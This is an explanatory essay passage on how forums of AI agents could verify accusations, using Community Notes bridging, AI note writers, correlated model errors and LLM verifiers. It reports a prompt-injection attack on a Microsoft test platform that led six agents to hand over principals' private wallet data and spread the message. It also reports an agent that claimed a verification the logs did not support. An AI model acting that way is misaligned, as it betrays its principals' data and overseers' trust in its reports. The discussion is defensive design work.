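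The reply also has to appear wherever the accusation does. ERC-8004 lets an agent's owner respond to feedback, but a program that reads only the average rating won't retrieve the response.

### Review by people who usually disagree

When the evidence needs interpretation, someone has to judge it. A majority vote would have convicted the target of the smear on Microsoft's forum. Community Notes uses a different method, called bridging, which favours notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, which predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

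*r*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* reflects how favourable ratings are overall, *i*ᵤ is the user's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint by the note's, which raises the predicted rating if the two have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The software estimates all these numbers from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics.

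The software chooses values that predict the ratings well, but it penalises large values of *μ*, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. It therefore attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can, so a note gets a high *i*ₙ only if raters with different viewpoints support it. In the original version, X showed a note publicly if its *i*ₙ was at least 0.40.

To see how this differs from a majority vote, suppose that 100 users rate each of two notes, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. Their viewpoints are either +1 or −1, and their leniency is zero. Let *μ* be 0.17, the value that *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) took from X's data. Ignoring the penalties, the results are:

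| Ratings | Share helpful | *i*ₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 users on one side say helpful, all 10 on the other say unhelpful | 90% | 0.33 | Not shown |
| 70% of each side say helpful | 70% | 0.53 | Shown |

X's earlier rule required 84% of ratings to be helpful, so it would have shown the first note but not the second. In this simplified version, recruiting another thousand supporters from the first note's side wouldn't raise its score.

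Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in surveys of Twitter (now X) users. In one, people who saw a note chosen by the old rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, while those who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely. The researchers had used this survey to choose an algorithm, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a later survey, the reduction was 26%, though that survey also included notes that scored too low for public display.

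There is some evidence that published notes are accurate, although agreement between opponents doesn't guarantee it. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. They also cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

Bridging can also fail under coordinated pressure. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status after about a day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the campaign caused the change. Investigators found at least twenty similar appeals by the account's Telegram channel and one other.

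New accounts are another weakness. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model treats new raters as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes, and that it gives all raters equal weight once it has allowed for their viewpoints. The paper proposes giving more weight to raters whose past ratings track the estimated quality of notes. In a test on 45 million real ratings, this method matched the old accuracy on widely rated notes with 26% to 40% fewer ratings, and it reduced the effect of simulated attacks. But the quality estimates come from the same pool of ratings, so a large enough group of colluders might be able to distort them.

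### AI writers with human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only humans rate them. X admitted its first AI writer under this arrangement in September 2025. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, report that a year later the number of notes reaching helpful status each day had risen by 86%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on X may explain part of the increase.

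In June 2026, the company's own program wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of the human ratings. It saved ratings partly by deleting notes that were doing badly after as few as three ratings. Human writers remained important, since 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI note.

X gives AI writers a kind of reputation that affects only how many notes they can write, not how each note is scored. A writer's hit rate is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total notes. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. An agent forum could treat accusers the same way, letting reliable ones submit more accusations while judging each accusation on its evidence.

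Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer on X for three months. Of its 1,614 notes, 13% reached helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes on the same posts. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes often came later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for human notes. The scoring system marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18). The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

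These studies measure whether people found the notes helpful, not whether the notes were true. A program that learns from ratings could get better at sounding neutral and well sourced without becoming more accurate.

### Agents built on the same few models

Bridging works best if people who disagree about most things also make different mistakes. Agents may not meet this condition, because their principals can give them opposing opinions while their underlying models share the same factual errors.

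*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. If three agents running on different companies' models support a claim, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

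An attacker could also run two groups of accounts that rate ordinary posts in opposite ways for a month, then have both groups support a false accusation. The software would count this as agreement between rivals. Community Notes required early contributors to have a verified phone number, which makes this attack harder, but many agent forums have no comparable check.

A forum might do better to look for agreement between principals with opposing interests, such as a competitor and a business partner of the accused, each with its own evidence. This would require knowing who the principals are. Alternatively, the forum could let only humans rate, as X does, but their time is scarce. On X, 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for reaching helpful status.

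### Language-model verifiers

A forum could also give the claim and the evidence to a language model and ask for a verdict. This is fast, but when most accusations are false, even an accurate model wrongly confirms many of them. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 accusations are true, and the model is right 90% of the time whether or not the accused is guilty. It would confirm 45 of the true accusations and 95 of the 950 false ones, so only 32% of the 140 accusations it confirmed would be true.

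Asking the same model again may not reveal that its answer is wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which students asked a model each of a set of hard science questions 50 times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate, so consistency was a poor guide to which model to trust. GPT-4.1 is an older model, so its error rate may not apply to current models.

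A second model is a better check, but it can share the first one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because they marked shared errors as correct. A verifier might therefore confirm a false accusation because it misreads the logs the same way the accuser did.

There appears to be no published figure for how accurately current models judge accusations about other agents. Until there is one, a forum would be safer using verifiers for steps others can repeat, such as finding a log entry and comparing its time and destination with the claim. Verifiers should treat all evidence as untrusted, since an attacker could hide instructions in a log file.

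### Recording the verdict and sending the correction

The verdict should list the exact claim, the evidence, the checker, the date, and whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it undecided. Other agents need to be able to inspect the verdict. Microsoft Research describes an agent that reported completing a verification when the system's logs did not support that report. The forum can update the accuser's track record as an accuser only if the verdict settled the claim. The forum should also distinguish a mistake from a deliberate lie.

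A note attached to the original post reaches later readers, but agents that have already read the post need a separate message. If the forum relies on agents to pass on the correction, and each tells 90% of the agents it had told about the accusation, only 73% of the agents three steps down the chain will hear the correction. A platform with provenance records could directly contact every agent that heard the accusation.

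Agents would also have to correct their memories. In the turnip stories, honest agents went on spreading the lie after the liar had left. If an agent stores a correction but leaves its old note unchanged, it may later retrieve only the note. If the correction includes an identifier for the original claim, the agent can find the notes that depend on that claim and amend them. It should also reconsider any decision it based on those notes, such as refusing to deal with the invoicing agent. Before making these changes, it should check the verdict itself, because a thief could forge a correction to clear its own name.

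### Slowing a claim during the check

An accusation can spread widely before anyone finishes checking it. If each reader passes it to three others, it reaches 120 agents in four steps. A limit of two steps would stop it at 12. But the limit has to apply to paraphrases as well as exact copies, or an agent that rewrites the message will restart the count. To enforce this, the platform would again need provenance records.

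A limit of two forwards would have kept one attack on Microsoft's platform from reaching three of the six agents in the test group. The attacker used a message to ask each agent to send over its principal's private wallet data and pass the instructions to another agent. All six complied, and the message kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions.

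A forum could also delay posts, or quarantine a suspicious message by hiding it until someone has checked it. Delays have to cover comments and private messages too. But if the forum quarantines anything that many new accounts repeat, a thief can get a true accusation hidden by registering fifty accounts to repeat it.

Only a few of these measures have been tested with agents. Microsoft's platform had posting delays and limits on tool use during the attacks, and Yan and colleagues tested citations and instructions to check sources in groups of five agents. Quarantine, provenance logs, limits on forwarding, checks on independence and corrections sent to every recipient remain proposals.

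### What checking costs

Checking takes time, and agents can act within minutes. On X, the smallest group of posts offered to AI note writers has the strongest signs that users want a correction, but half of those posts were more than ten hours old when they entered the group. Posts entered the largest group sooner, at a median age of about three hours, but a much smaller share of them needed a note.

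A cautious system also holds back true warnings. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* shows that only 10.9% of proposed notes are visible on X. Many of the others may be poor, but some are probably accurate and never got enough support. If an agent forum hid 100 accusations of theft for a day and five were true, 95 innocent agents would avoid a day of suspicion, but five guilty agents could keep stealing during that time.

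The forum could reduce this harm by privately telling the purchasing agent that an unverified accusation exists. Waiting a day before handing over a year of records would usually cause few problems. However, a competitor could keep delaying the invoicing agent's sales with new accusations, so the forum would have to restrict accusers whose earlier claims it had refuted.

Provenance records also reduce privacy. They can reveal which companies are negotiating with each other and may expose a witness to retaliation. A platform could store hashes of messages and ask for the text only during a dispute. This would still reveal who contacted whom, and hashes can't match a paraphrase to its source.

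Whoever runs the checks also gains power over everyone else's reputation. They can choose which accusations to examine first and leave an innocent competitor under suspicion for weeks. X publishes its scoring code and ratings, which let Goyal and colleagues study the system's weaknesses and test a replacement. Such openness would be harder for an agent forum, because much of its evidence would be private logs. The forum could let the accused appeal to a second checker with no ties to the first, but this would lengthen the wait and give another party access to the logs.
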